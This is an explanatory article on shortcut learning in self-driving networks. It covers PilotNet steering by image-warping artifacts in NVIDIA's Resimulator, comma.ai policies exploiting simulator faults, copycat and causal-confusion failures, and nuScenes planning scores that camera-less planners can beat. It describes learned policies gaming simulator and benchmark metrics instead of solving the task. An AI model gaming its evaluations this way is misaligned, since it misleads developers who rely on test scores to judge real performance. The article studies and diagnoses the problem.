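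Even with a general-purpose detector, people still have a lot to check. In KITTI, someone who checked every Grounding DINO detection that didn't match a label would find almost all of the errors, but only 1.78% of the checks, or about one in 56, would reveal one. If they started with the most confident detections and stopped at the best balance between finding errors and avoiding wasted checks, they would find 62% of the errors. Three specialised methods found only 16% to 34%, although such methods had done well in earlier tests with artificial errors.

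The same group had already studied KITTI's pedestrian labels in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025). They found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or badly placed, and that even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors. Their most careful procedure took nearly four minutes of human work per box, which included drawing the box and having dozens of people say what it contained. They warn that corrections made with less human work can introduce more errors than they remove.

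### Better in the simulator, worse on the road

The fault that NVIDIA's team discovered in mid-2019 involved the Augmented Resimulator and did not come from careless labelling. This program let a network drive in closed loop through recordings of real roads. At each step, the program took the recorded image closest to the simulated car's position and transformed it to show the view from exactly there. The network predicted a path from this image, and the program moved the car along that path. A wheel touching a lane boundary counted as a failure.

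For years, networks that did better in the Resimulator had also done better on the road, and the team had come to rely on it. In mid-2019 they added training data, adjusted the network's design and changed how they sampled examples. The average distance between failures in the Resimulator kept rising, but the car became less stable on the road.

The first clue came from recordings of lane changes that someone had accidentally included in the simulator tests. The networks were trained only to stay in their lane, so they should have continued straight ahead. Instead they changed lanes perfectly, following the human driver's path.

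The team realised that the networks were steering by the distortions left by the image transformation. The program transformed the images only when the simulated car strayed from the human driver's exact path, so distortions appeared only then. A network could therefore follow any human driver, even across a lane line, by steering to keep the distortions small, which the team called cheating.

The developers had unknowingly encouraged the network to steer by image distortions. They tried many changes to the data and the network and kept those that raised the simulator score, including changes that raised it by making the network more sensitive to distortions. Bojarski and colleagues compare this to training by hand, with the developers adjusting the network's settings to maximise the simulator score, just as a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

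### How a leaning pole reveals the label

The transformation was the same one the team used for augmentation. To show how the road would look from further left or right, software needs the distance to each point in the image. NVIDIA's software did not have these distances, so it treated everything below the horizon as lying on flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away.

As in ALVINN's shifted images, nearby ground has to move further than distant ground. The number of pixels m by which a point on the ground should move is

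m = y · s / h

where y is the point's distance below the horizon in pixels, s is the sideways shift and h is the height of the camera above the road. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres high and the software shifts the view by half a metre. A point 90 pixels below the horizon moves 30 pixels, a point 30 pixels below it moves 10, and a point on the horizon stays where it is.

This is correct for lane lines but wrong for a pole beside the road. All parts of the pole are about equally far away, so if the camera really moved, the whole pole would move by the same amount and stay upright. The software instead moves the base of the pole 30 pixels, a point higher up 10 pixels, and everything above the horizon not at all. The part of the pole below the horizon therefore leans one pixel sideways for every three pixels of height. This slope is s/h, so it is the same for every upright edge in the image,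 whether near or far. A network that detects the slope can calculate the shift without finding the lane.

The shift, in turn, determined the label, because at that time the label for a shifted image was a path back to where the human had driven. If the software had moved the view half a metre to the left, the correct answer was always to move half a metre to the right. The network could therefore use the leaning poles as a shortcut, since they appeared in almost every shifted image and were perfectly correlated with the correct answer.

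Bojarski and colleagues had noticed the distortions in 2016 but wrote that they "don't pose a big problem for network training". This was reasonable, because experiments had shown that shifted images helped the car to drive. Ordinary tests would not have changed their view, because held-out images shifted with the same software contain the same cue, as did every image that the Resimulator transformed.

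On a real road, the poles stand upright wherever the car is. Upright poles correspond to a shift of zero, so a network that relies on their slope tends to predict that the car is already on the right path. It then makes little or no correction when the car has drifted towards the edge of its lane.

The team also observed cheating on artificial images of a completely flat world, which had no poles or other upright objects that could lean. They concluded that networks can also use pixel-level effects that people cannot see. They did not identify these effects, but one possibility is the slight blur that any such transformation leaves, which varies with the size of the shift.

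### A test with two drives on the same highway

To measure how much a network relied on distortions, the team drove the same route on the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, first close to the left edge of the lane and then close to the right edge of the same lane. The team then let a network drive through each recording in the Resimulator.

A network that steers by the road should drive in the same part of the lane in both simulations. A network that steers by the distortions will be drawn towards the human's path, to the left in one and to the right in the other. The team called this effect model affinity to perturbation artifacts, or MAPA, and defined a score for it:

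MAPA = ½ · |(y_L − ȳ)/d_L + (y_R − ȳ)/d_R| × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the left and right recordings, and ȳ is the average of the two. The human driver's average distances are d_L and d_R. Distances are positive to the left of the centre and negative to the right.

In the team's worked example, the human drives 1 metre left of centre and then 1 metre right of it, while the network drives half a metre left and then half a metre right. This gives ȳ = 0, and

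MAPA = ½ · |0.5/1 + (−0.5)/(−1)| × 100% = 50%

When the human stays equally far from the centre on both drives, the score is the distance between the network's two average positions divided by the distance between the human's two average positions. In the example, that is 1 metre divided by 2 metres, or 50%. A network that exactly copies the human scores 100%.

Subtracting ȳ removes any constant tendency to drive on one side. A network that drives 30 centimetres left of centre in both recordings scores 0%, because the human's position did not affect where it drove. A low score therefore shows only that the network's simulator results are free of this distortion effect, not that the network drives well.

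Networks trained on human paths and tuned for a high simulator score often had MAPA scores above 50%. The team then switched to labels based on the lane centre, which human labellers had marked. Networks trained on these labels scored less than 5%, and the team describes their driving on the road as excellent. The report doesn't give the number of networks compared or road figures for either group, but such a large drop is hard to explain unless the earlier networks had been relying on the distortions.

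### Why it helped that the drivers wandered

The change of labels worked only because human drivers don't stay exactly in the centre of the lane. NVIDIA's drivers typically wandered with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, so the recordings included undistorted images taken from off-centre positions.

In two invented examples of this effect, the software shifts the view 40 centimetres to the left, so the poles lean by the same amount in both.

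| Driver's position | Shift added by software | Apparent position | Label based on driver's path | Label based on lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm left of centre | 40 cm left | 60 cm left | Move 40 cm right | Move 60 cm right |
| 20 cm right of centre | 40 cm left | 20 cm left | Move 40 cm right | Move 20 cm right |

When the labels are based on the driver's path, the network can predict the right answer from the poles in both cases. Labels based on the lane centre differ by 40 centimetres between the two cases even though the poles look the same, so the network can tell the cases apart only by the position of the lane.

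The same holds over many examples. Suppose the drivers' wandering has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and the software's shifts have one of 40, twice as large, which is the ratio the team used in 2016. With lane-centre labels, a network that relied only on the distortions would typically be wrong by 20 centimetres, while one that relied on the lane lines could be exactly right. With the old labels, which were based on the driver's path, a network that relied only on the distortions could be exactly right. One that relied on the lane lines would typically be wrong by at least 18 centimetres, because it couldn't tell how much of the car's apparent position came from the driver and how much from the software.

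The new labels weaken the cue but don't remove it. In this example the shifts still account for 40² / (40² + 20²), or 80%, of the variance in the correct answer. A network could predict that answer fairly well from the distortions alone, but training will favour the lane lines if it can learn to find them accurately. Switching labels would have made no difference if the drivers had kept perfectly to the centre, because the two kinds of label would have been identical.

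The team also reduced the cue by using all three cameras. For each training example, the software picked one at random and transformed its image to the desired position. Suppose one camera is 50 centimetres left of the central one. To show the view from 40 centimetres left of centre, the software would shift the central camera's viewpoint 40 centimetres left or the left camera's viewpoint 10 centimetres right, so images for the same position would have very different distortions.

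These solutions made PilotNet more dependent on its labellers, because a lane-centre label is only as accurate as the lane edges that someone has marked. A recorded path doesn't require anyone to judge where the lane is.

### The same problem in comma.ai's simulators

comma.ai trains its networks in simulation too, and it ran into the same problem. An early simulator of theirs warped recorded images as though everything in them lay on the road surface. Networks trained in it learned to recognise how, and in which direction, an image was warped. On the road, where there was no warping, they predicted that the car was already on the ideal path and failed to correct its mistakes.

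The company later built a simulator that estimates the distance to each point in the image and moves the points accordingly. This keeps a pole upright if the estimate is right, but faults remain where the estimate is wrong, where the software has to invent what was hidden behind an object, and where lights and reflections behave unrealistically at night. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) report that some of these faults vary with how far the simulated camera has moved from the recorded one, and that the driving policy used them to predict the right action. A comma.ai post with the same title adds that the company typically limits such movements to less than 4 metres to keep the faults small.

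comma.ai used two safeguards against this. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0*, it tested networks with different methods of estimating distance, so that a network relying on the faults of one method would do worse with another. NVIDIA's original Resimulator lacked this protection because it used the same transformation as the training. The check can still miss faults that all the methods share, such as reflections that they all misjudge.

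The other safeguard limits how much information the part of the network that processes images can pass to the part that plans the driving. Goff and colleagues set this limit at roughly 700 bits, which is meant to leave room for the shape of the road and the traffic on it, but not for subtle distortions. However, the limit can also exclude details that would help the car drive.

Giving up simulation would not have been a good solution. Goff and colleagues also trained a network on recordings alone, and it predicted human driving more accurately than the networks trained in simulators. But it passed only 5 of 24 tests of whether it would return to the centre of the lane.

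comma.ai has since moved to a world model, a neural network that generates video of what the car would see after a given movement. In *openpilot 0.10* the world model supplied the actions that the policy learned to copy, while the older simulator still produced the images. *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, is the first version whose driving policy trained entirely on images and actions from the world model. This model has 2 billion weights and trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, or about 42,000 hours.

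The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* confirm that policies trained in the older, hand-coded simulators learned to cheat, and that the risk of cheating had limited how much the company could improve them. They predict this will not happen with the new simulator as long as the policy is smaller than the world model. The reasoning is that more data and computation will make the generated images more realistic, and that a small network can't exploit a much larger one.

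The company reports no test of this prediction, and the argument about size is not conclusive, because detecting a flaw can be much easier than avoiding it. A network needs very few weights to measure the slope of a pole, however large the program that drew it. The world model could also introduce a new kind of cue. To generate images that lead back to a good path, it receives video of where the recorded car went a few seconds later, and traces of that information could end up in the images. Developers could adapt NVIDIA's test to look for this by generating simulations from recordings of cars driven left and right of centre and checking whether the policy drifts to the same side as the human driver.

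## Networks that copy the car's own past motion, 2018 to 2026

PilotNet's distortion shortcut came from software that altered the images, but the car's own recent motion provides a shortcut even in unaltered recordings. A driver's actions change slowly relative to how often the car records them, so the driver's action a tenth of a second ago nearly always predicts the current one well. A network that can infer the car's recent motion can therefore score well by predicting that the motion will continue.

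### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a hypothetical case in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driving well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the indicator is on.

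Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The driver brakes, and the brake indicator comes on. A moment later, the light is still on because of the earlier braking, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian hasn't left the road. The light and the braking therefore coincide in almost every image, although the light has no influence on the driver.

In the recordings, the brake indicator light comes on after the expert brakes, so a network that sees the light can learn to brake whenever it is on. When the network drives, the light depends on its own earlier action. If the network has not yet braked, the light is off, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Held-out recordings cannot expose this form of causal confusion, because an expert was driving in those too.

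### One error in 300 images

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and records ten images a second. The driver holds the brake for all 300 images and then pulls away. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only once, when the driver sets off. A network that uses the traffic light but misreads one image in 100 would make about three errors, so behaviour cloning would favour the copying rule. On the road, however, a network that followed the copying rule would never set off, whereas the one that uses the light would do so within a few tenths of a second of the change to green.

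More data of the same kind doesn't help. A hundred such stops give the copying rule 100 errors in 30,000 images, which is the same error rate. A copying network has a low error on both its training examples and new ones. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that this is not overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

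De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in results Wang and colleagues had published on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Wang's team trained two networks of the same design on overhead views of the road, and also gave one of them the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
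|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The near-doubling in collisions is weak evidence by itself because the margins are wide (±5.72 and ±2.55), but this network did worse on all three driving measures.

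Several other teams had similar results. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six earlier studies in which policies that received a history of observations did worse than policies that received only the present one. It also notes that a network can copy past actions without being given a record of them, because it can often infer them from a sequence of images. Removing one source of this information may therefore just lead the network to use another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone control, a network that no longer received its last command copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

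*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes a test for copying. A simple program predicts each action from the actions just before it, first for the expert and then for the trained policy. If the policy's actions are easier to predict, the policy is probably copying. They were easier to predict in every task the researchers tried. The test is useful because it needs no artificial cue, but a policy that merely smooths out the expert's small corrections would also be easier to predict.

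### ChauffeurNet and the missing trail

Waymo's researchers had already run into the problem. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples, equal to some 60 days of driving. Separate software detected the car's surroundings and drew them from above for the network, which did not use camera images directly. The drawing covered an 80-metre square and showed lanes, traffic lights, stop signs and other road users. One layer showed the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. The network used the drawing to predict the car's path for the next two seconds.

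The dots get closer together as a car slows down. Bansal and colleagues explain that a network can "cheat" by extending this trail. In a recording of an expert approaching a stop sign, the dots soon bunch up, so the network can predict the stop without using the sign. When the network drives, the dots record its own motion. The car hasn't slowed down yet, so the dots are evenly spaced, and the network continues past the sign.

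To fix this, they hid the trail of the car's past positions in a random half of the training examples, leaving only its current position. In those examples, the network could predict the expert's braking only from the rest of the drawing. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes later planners whose training uses the same idea, hiding either the car's own state or the vehicle in front.

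Removing the trail completely would have left the network without a direct measurement of the car's speed. In an example without the trail, its prediction of the car's next position covered a wide range of possible speeds.

Hiding the trail at random does not rule out copying, because a network could learn to use the stop sign only when the trail is missing and copy the trail otherwise. On the road, the trail is always present. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested their final network in 20 simulated scenarios, with and without a stop sign. It behaved correctly in all of them, which is good evidence that it was responding to the sign.

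The test does not show how much of this was due to hiding the trail, because every network the team compared had trained that way. The final network had also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for hitting objects or leaving the road. The team had removed long stops from the recordings too, which would have weakened the link between being stopped and staying stopped.

The network trained by imitation alone predicted recorded paths more accurately than the final version. In simulated tests with a parked car, however, it hit the car in about half of the scenarios and sometimes got stuck behind it. The final version hit the car in 10% of the scenarios.

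### Cars that would not start again

In 2019, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues reported the opposite failure in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*: cars stopped and did not start again. They trained their network on recordings of a program driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed, which it needed to decide whether to accelerate or brake.

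In the recordings, a stopped car was usually waiting at a red light or behind another vehicle, and in the next image it was still stopped. The network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. They counted an attempted trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before the time limit.

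They then trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of trips that failed through inertia rose as they added data. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours did best, especially in dense traffic and in weather or a town that the training data didn't include. All 100 hours came from a single town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra recordings mostly showed the same streets and the same kinds of waiting. More varied data might have improved the results.

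Their remedy was to also train the network to estimate the car's speed from the image alone. The same part of the network processed images for both tasks, so it had to detect things that help to predict speed, such as free space ahead, bends and traffic lights. The driving output could then use these too instead of relying on the measured speed. In a new town and new weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

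Chance also had a large effect. Of two networks trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, one often ran into other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Across 12 training runs, Codevilla and colleagues found that the success rate in traffic could change by up to 42%.

A developer can also eliminate inertia just by making the car accelerate more readily, but the car then collides more often. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, measured both problems in CARLA. In one town, an existing imitation system failed through inertia on 40% of trips and collided on 25%. A version that followed the same planned path at constant speed never got stuck but collided on 71%.

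Samsami and colleagues' own system reduced inertia to 6% and collisions to 14%. It compressed a picture of the surrounding traffic into 128 numbers and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the expert's speed. Both were related to the vehicle in front. When the system used all 128 numbers, it did nearly as well overall, with 4% inertia and 18% collisions. Selecting the two supposed causes therefore accounted for little of the improvement in that town. It helped more when they adapted the system to an unfamiliar town with only 100 examples, where it cut the combined failure rate from 38% to 29%.

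### Choosing the causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues proposed to find the true causes by experiment. Their method describes each situation x by n separate quantities, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead and whether the brake light is on. A list G of n ones and zeros says which of these the policy may use. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, too many to train a network for each, so a single network f learns all the policies at once:

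π_G(x) = f([x ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which sets every excluded quantity to zero. The network also receives G, so it can tell an excluded quantity from one that really is zero. During training, the program draws values of G at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining quantities. Afterwards, an engineer can choose any G and get the policy for that set of causes.

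The pedestrian and the brake light allow four policies, which use both inputs, only one of them, or neither. One way to choose among the policies is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where they disagree most. For example, if a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, the pedestrian-only policy brakes and the light-only policy does not. The expert would brake, which is evidence against relying on the light. The other way is to let the policies drive and compare their scores.

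For the Atari game *Pong*, de Haan and colleagues used 30 quantities, which can form about a billion lists. To avoid trying them all, they assumed that each quantity raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else is on the list, so their program has to estimate only about 30 amounts. After each trial, it updates these estimates and picks promising lists more often.

They tested the method on five simple tasks, none of which involved realistic driving. The tasks were getting an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a simulated one-legged robot and playing three Atari games. In each, they planted a false cue by giving the network the previous action, either as an extra input or as a symbol on the game screen. For the car and the robot, a few dozen trial runs brought performance close to that of a network trained without the planted cue. DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations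 a policy reaches, needed hundreds of expert labels for the car and tens of thousands for the robot to get similar results.

Trial runs removed the harm done by the cue in two of the three Atari games, but asking the expert did not work for these games. De Haan and colleagues also tried hiding inputs at random, as in ChauffeurNet. This helped with the car and the robot, but with only one of the games.

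Trial runs are harder to do with real cars, because some of the policies being tested will brake only when the brake light is on. A simulator removes the danger but can add false cues, as NVIDIA's did. The method also needs quantities that separate causes from coincidences. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the hill-climbing car's three inputs, the results got worse. For camera images, another network has to find suitable quantities first.

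### Why recordings alone cannot settle the choice

De Haan and colleagues also tried to find the causes without experiments, using a standard statistical test. If a quantity influences the expert, knowing it should help predict the expert's action even when the previous situation and action are already known.

In the hill-climbing task, the two real causes provided 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the planted cue provided 0.654. Once the previous situation and action were known, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the causes and 0.027 for the cue. By this test, none of the three would have appeared to matter. The real causes, the car's present position and speed, add no information because they follow exactly from its previous position, speed and action.

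A better test would not remove the underlying difficulty. In the dashboard example, the recordings show the light on only when the driver has just braked. To find out whether the light affects the driver, someone would have to turn it on without braking, for instance by hand, and watch whether the driver reacts. More recordings of ordinary driving would not include this.

Assumptions can sometimes replace the experiment. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, note that an expert's policy generally cannot be identified from recordings without such assumptions. They study cases in which hidden disturbances affect both the situation and the recorded action. Their method works if a disturbance is added to the action the expert intended and stops having an effect after a known number of steps.

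Suppose that gusts of wind push a car sideways and that each gust affects it for only one second. Observations from more than a second ago are then independent of the present gust, so a program can use them to separate the driver's intention from the wind. Shao and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks, where it worked better than earlier methods, but they did not test it on driving. The longer a disturbance lasts, the older the observations have to be, and the less informative they are about the present.

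### Guiding the network with gaze, a language model or lane lines

Since expert queries and trial drives are expensive, recent work mostly gives the network extra hints about what matters. Some hints come from eye trackers, because drivers tend to look at whatever they are reacting to. In *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019), a gaze-guided network drove 58.5% further between infractions in a simulator than the same network without gaze.

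For *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues recorded people's eye movements while they played Atari games and drove in CARLA. They turned the gaze data for each image into a map that was bright where the person had looked at that moment or shortly before or after. During training, they penalised the network for any difference between this map and the parts of the image that most activated its internal units. The trained network does not need an eye tracker.

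Some of the Atari tests added the previous action to the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Over 15 games, gaze guidance raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain behaviour cloning with this cue present, compared with 13.0% without it. Gaze guidance did not always recover the full score lost to the cue. In *Demon Attack*, the cue cut the plain network's score from 734 to 263, and gaze guidance raised it only to 437.

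The CARLA tests had no planted cue. Gaze guidance improved the driving score, which combines progress along the route with safety, by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Gains of this size are uncertain because Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network per method in these tests, and Codevilla and colleagues found that results differ between random seeds.

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaced the eye tracker with a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images. The model takes 25 images from a recording, summarises the task and lists the objects that might appear. A detector finds and follows these objects, and the model selects the ones that matter for the expert's action at that point. It would normally select a pedestrian on the road but might leave out one on the pavement. Training then penalises the driving network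 for strong internal activity in other parts of the image.

For their planted-cue test in CARLA, they added icons along the top edge of each image. A red circle stood for the brake light, and arrows showed the previous steering and throttle. Their method's driving scores, out of 100, were as follows.

| Routes | No planted cue | Planted icons |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 62.36 | 44.73 |
| New | 30.17 | 26.76 |

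On the training routes, the icons lowered the network's score by more than a quarter, even though its training had discouraged it from using that part of the image. The drop on new routes was smaller than the uncertainty from 20 test drives. Without the icons, plain behaviour cloning scored 47.83 on the training routes and 12.20 on new ones, so the guidance clearly helped overall. Gong and colleagues found that, with icons, the guided network beat every method guided by human gaze, including GABRIL, on both sets of routes.

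In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Huawei, changed the labels instead. They argue that causal confusion comes partly from noise in the expert's path, such as small deviations within the lane that nothing in the scene explains. Their training program moves each point of the recorded path to the centre of the lane if the centre is close enough. It also trains the network to choose a lane and penalises planned paths that would overlap with the predicted positions of other vehicles. NVIDIA had also moved PilotNet's labels to the lane centre, but to make image distortions less useful as a cue.

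On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes in CARLA, this raised the driving score to 78.08, from 42.35 for the older system it was based on. The share of routes completed without a fault rose from 15% to 48.64%, but the comfort score fell from 46.01 to 12.37. The test had no planted cue, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from less causal confusion. Penalising collisions would improve driving even in a network without causal confusion. In tests of only merging and overtaking, adding that penalty raised the success rate from 34.1% to 54.17%.

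### What planted cues prove about natural ones

Researchers can test the effect of a cue by deliberately adding it to the training data, then training the same network on the same driving without it. If performance drops only when the cue is present, the cue is responsible. Such tests have shown that networks will use a record of the previous action when given one, and that this can ruin their performance while improving their predictions.

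But an icon in a corner is an easy cue to remove. It stays in one place, away from anything a driver needs to look at, so a gaze map excludes it automatically. It is also useless for driving, so removing it does no harm. The car's own motion is harder to remove, because a network needs the car's speed to brake in time, and the evidence of that speed is spread over the whole scene. For example, the growth of the car ahead from one image to the next shows both that there is something to brake for and how the network's own car has been moving. A gaze map cannot separate the two. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for copying over time.

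A method's success against planted icons is therefore weak evidence that it would fix the inertia problem. A better test would count failures to stop and failures to restart in ordinary recordings, over several training runs.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested whether a planner trained by imitation copies the car's past motion. They took 3,888 recorded scenes from Waymo's public data, kept the first second of motion and added new destinations, so that the same history could precede a left turn, a right turn or driving straight. The extended set had 9,096 test cases. The planner reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes but only about 21% of the extended set, and the share of cases counted as stuck rose from 33% to 61%.

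These figures probably overstate the copying. The test counted a car as stuck if it did not reach the destination, crash or leave the road, so a car that drove smoothly down the wrong street also counted as stuck. The planner produced six possible paths and followed the most probable one, regardless of the destination. When Zhou and colleagues picked the path that ended nearest to the destination, the success rate rose to 31%. The remaining gap may be partly due to harder manoeuvres.

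They then added reinforcement learning, in which the policy learned by trial and error and was rewarded for reaching the destination without hitting anything. In the extended set, this raised the success rate from 31% to 50% and cut stuck cases from 45% to 1%. But collisions rose from 16% to 22%, and cases where the car left the road rose from 9% to 27%. Samsami and colleagues had also found that a car has more chances to crash when it no longer stands still.

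Using language models to drive does not avoid the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says shortcut learning remains an open challenge for end-to-end driving, and warns that improvements from adding language may come from new shortcuts in the text. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites work that attributes the problem to the distribution shift that arises when a policy's own actions feed back into its input, rather than to causal confusion. DAgger can help under either explanation, but the expert's answers are expensive. The cheaper remedies each address one form of copying, and none has been shown to work on the other forms.

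## The nuScenes benchmark: a test that could not reveal the fault

A network that copies the car's own motion can predict recordings well and still drive badly, so it will score well on a test based on such predictions. The most common test of end-to-end systems in the early 2020s was of this kind. It used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 20-second scenes that the company nuTonomy recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. They released the data so that researchers could train and compare networks that detect and track objects. They chose scenes for that purpose, and a road full of interesting objects can still be very easy to drive.

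Other researchers later used the same recordings to test planning. The network receives the sensor data at one moment and predicts where the car will be at six points over the next three seconds. The main score is the L2 error, the straight-line distance in metres between a predicted position (x̂, ŷ) and the recorded one (x, y):

L2 = √((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²)

Papers usually report this error for one, two and three seconds, along with the mean of the three figures. Some take only the error at the end of each period, while others average the errors at all the points up to it. If the six errors over three seconds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres, the three-second score is 1.2 metres by the first method and 0.57 metres by the second. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the official code of two well-known systems, ST-P3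 and VAD, computes the scores differently from the official code of a third, UniAD.

The other score is the collision rate. A program places a box the size of the car at each predicted position and checks whether it overlaps another road user's position at that moment in the recording. The other road users cannot react, so if the network plans to drive more slowly than the human did, a recorded car behind may run through the box.

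Researchers had reasons to trust these scores. The images came from real streets, and the error kept falling as systems became more elaborate, from 2.11 metres for ST-P3 to 1.03 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD. All three detect what is around the car before they plan a path, so better perception seemed to be producing better plans. However, VAD also received the car's speed, acceleration and past positions.

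### A planner without cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested how much of the score required seeing the road. They trained a network that received only 21 numbers. Twelve described the car's last four positions and headings, six described its current speed and acceleration, including rotation, and three represented a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network had about 282,000 weights and was trained on a single graphics processor.

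| System | Average L2 error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 | 0.31% |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.14% |
| No cameras: past positions only | 0.97 | 0.49% |
| … plus acceleration | 0.49 | 0.30% |
| … plus speed | 0.35 | 0.23% |
| … plus command | 0.29 | 0.19% |

The network without cameras had a lower L2 error than either full system. Its collision rate was higher than VAD's, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also unreliable because it divided the ground into half-metre squares, so a car that passed close to an obstacle could appear to touch it. As a result, about 2% of the human drivers' paths counted as collisions. With 0.6-metre squares, the figure on the evaluation data rose to 3%.

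The command also revealed part of the answer, because it was derived from the path that the network was supposed to predict. It was "turn left" if the recorded car ended up more than two metres to the left within three seconds. The full systems received similar commands, so this doesn't explain why the small network beat them.

Two stronger objections were that UniAD's figure came from a different scoring method and that the car's past positions came from a human driver, who would not be there when the network drove. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addressed both by removing the past positions from the small network and scoring every system with the same code. The main result held, with the small network's average error at 0.35 metres, against 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for a version of UniAD whose planner also received ego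 status.

### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues then took a trained VAD and altered its inputs. They also introduced the curb collision rate, the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road.

| Change to VAD's input | Average L2 error (m) | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Artificial snow in the images | 0.45 | 0.32% | 2.82% |
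| All images blank | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed input halved | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed input set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects or lane markings, but its L2 error rose by only 9 centimetres. This is the strongest evidence that its planning hardly used the cameras. Its reaction to false speeds is weaker evidence, because even a good planner needs to know the car's speed and would make errors if given the wrong one. In a version of VAD without ego status, blank images raised the error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. The same design could evidently use its cameras, but relied on them far less when it had the speed.

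The curb collision rate revealed differences that the older scores had hidden. A rule that continued straight ahead at the current speed had an average L2 error of 0.83 metres, better than the 1.03 metres of a UniAD without ego status, but 8.62% of its paths crossed the edge of the road. The figure was 1.59% for UniAD with ego status in its planner and 2.93% for the small network without cameras.

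The new measure, the curb collision rate, also revealed a side effect of UniAD's final step, which moves its planned path away from other vehicles. The step cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. But the curb collision rate can be misleading. VAD had its best result when the speed input was zero, because it then planned to stay almost still.

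### How straight roads hide a bad planner

Li and colleagues report that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. Straight driving makes up 87% of the samples used for evaluation. To see how this affects an average, suppose a test has 100 clips. In 87 of them the car drives straight while accelerating at 0.1 metres per second squared. In the other 13 it follows a bend with a radius of 15 metres at a steady 5 metres per second. Planner A always continues straight ahead at the current speed.

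On the straight clips, A's error after t seconds is ½ × 0.1 × t², which gives 5, 20 and 45 centimetres after one, two and three seconds, or 0.23 metres on average. In the bends the errors are 0.83, 3.29 and 7.29 metres, or 3.81 on average, and the car would probably leave the road. Yet the score for the whole test is

0.87 × 0.23 + 0.13 × 3.81 ≈ 0.70 metres

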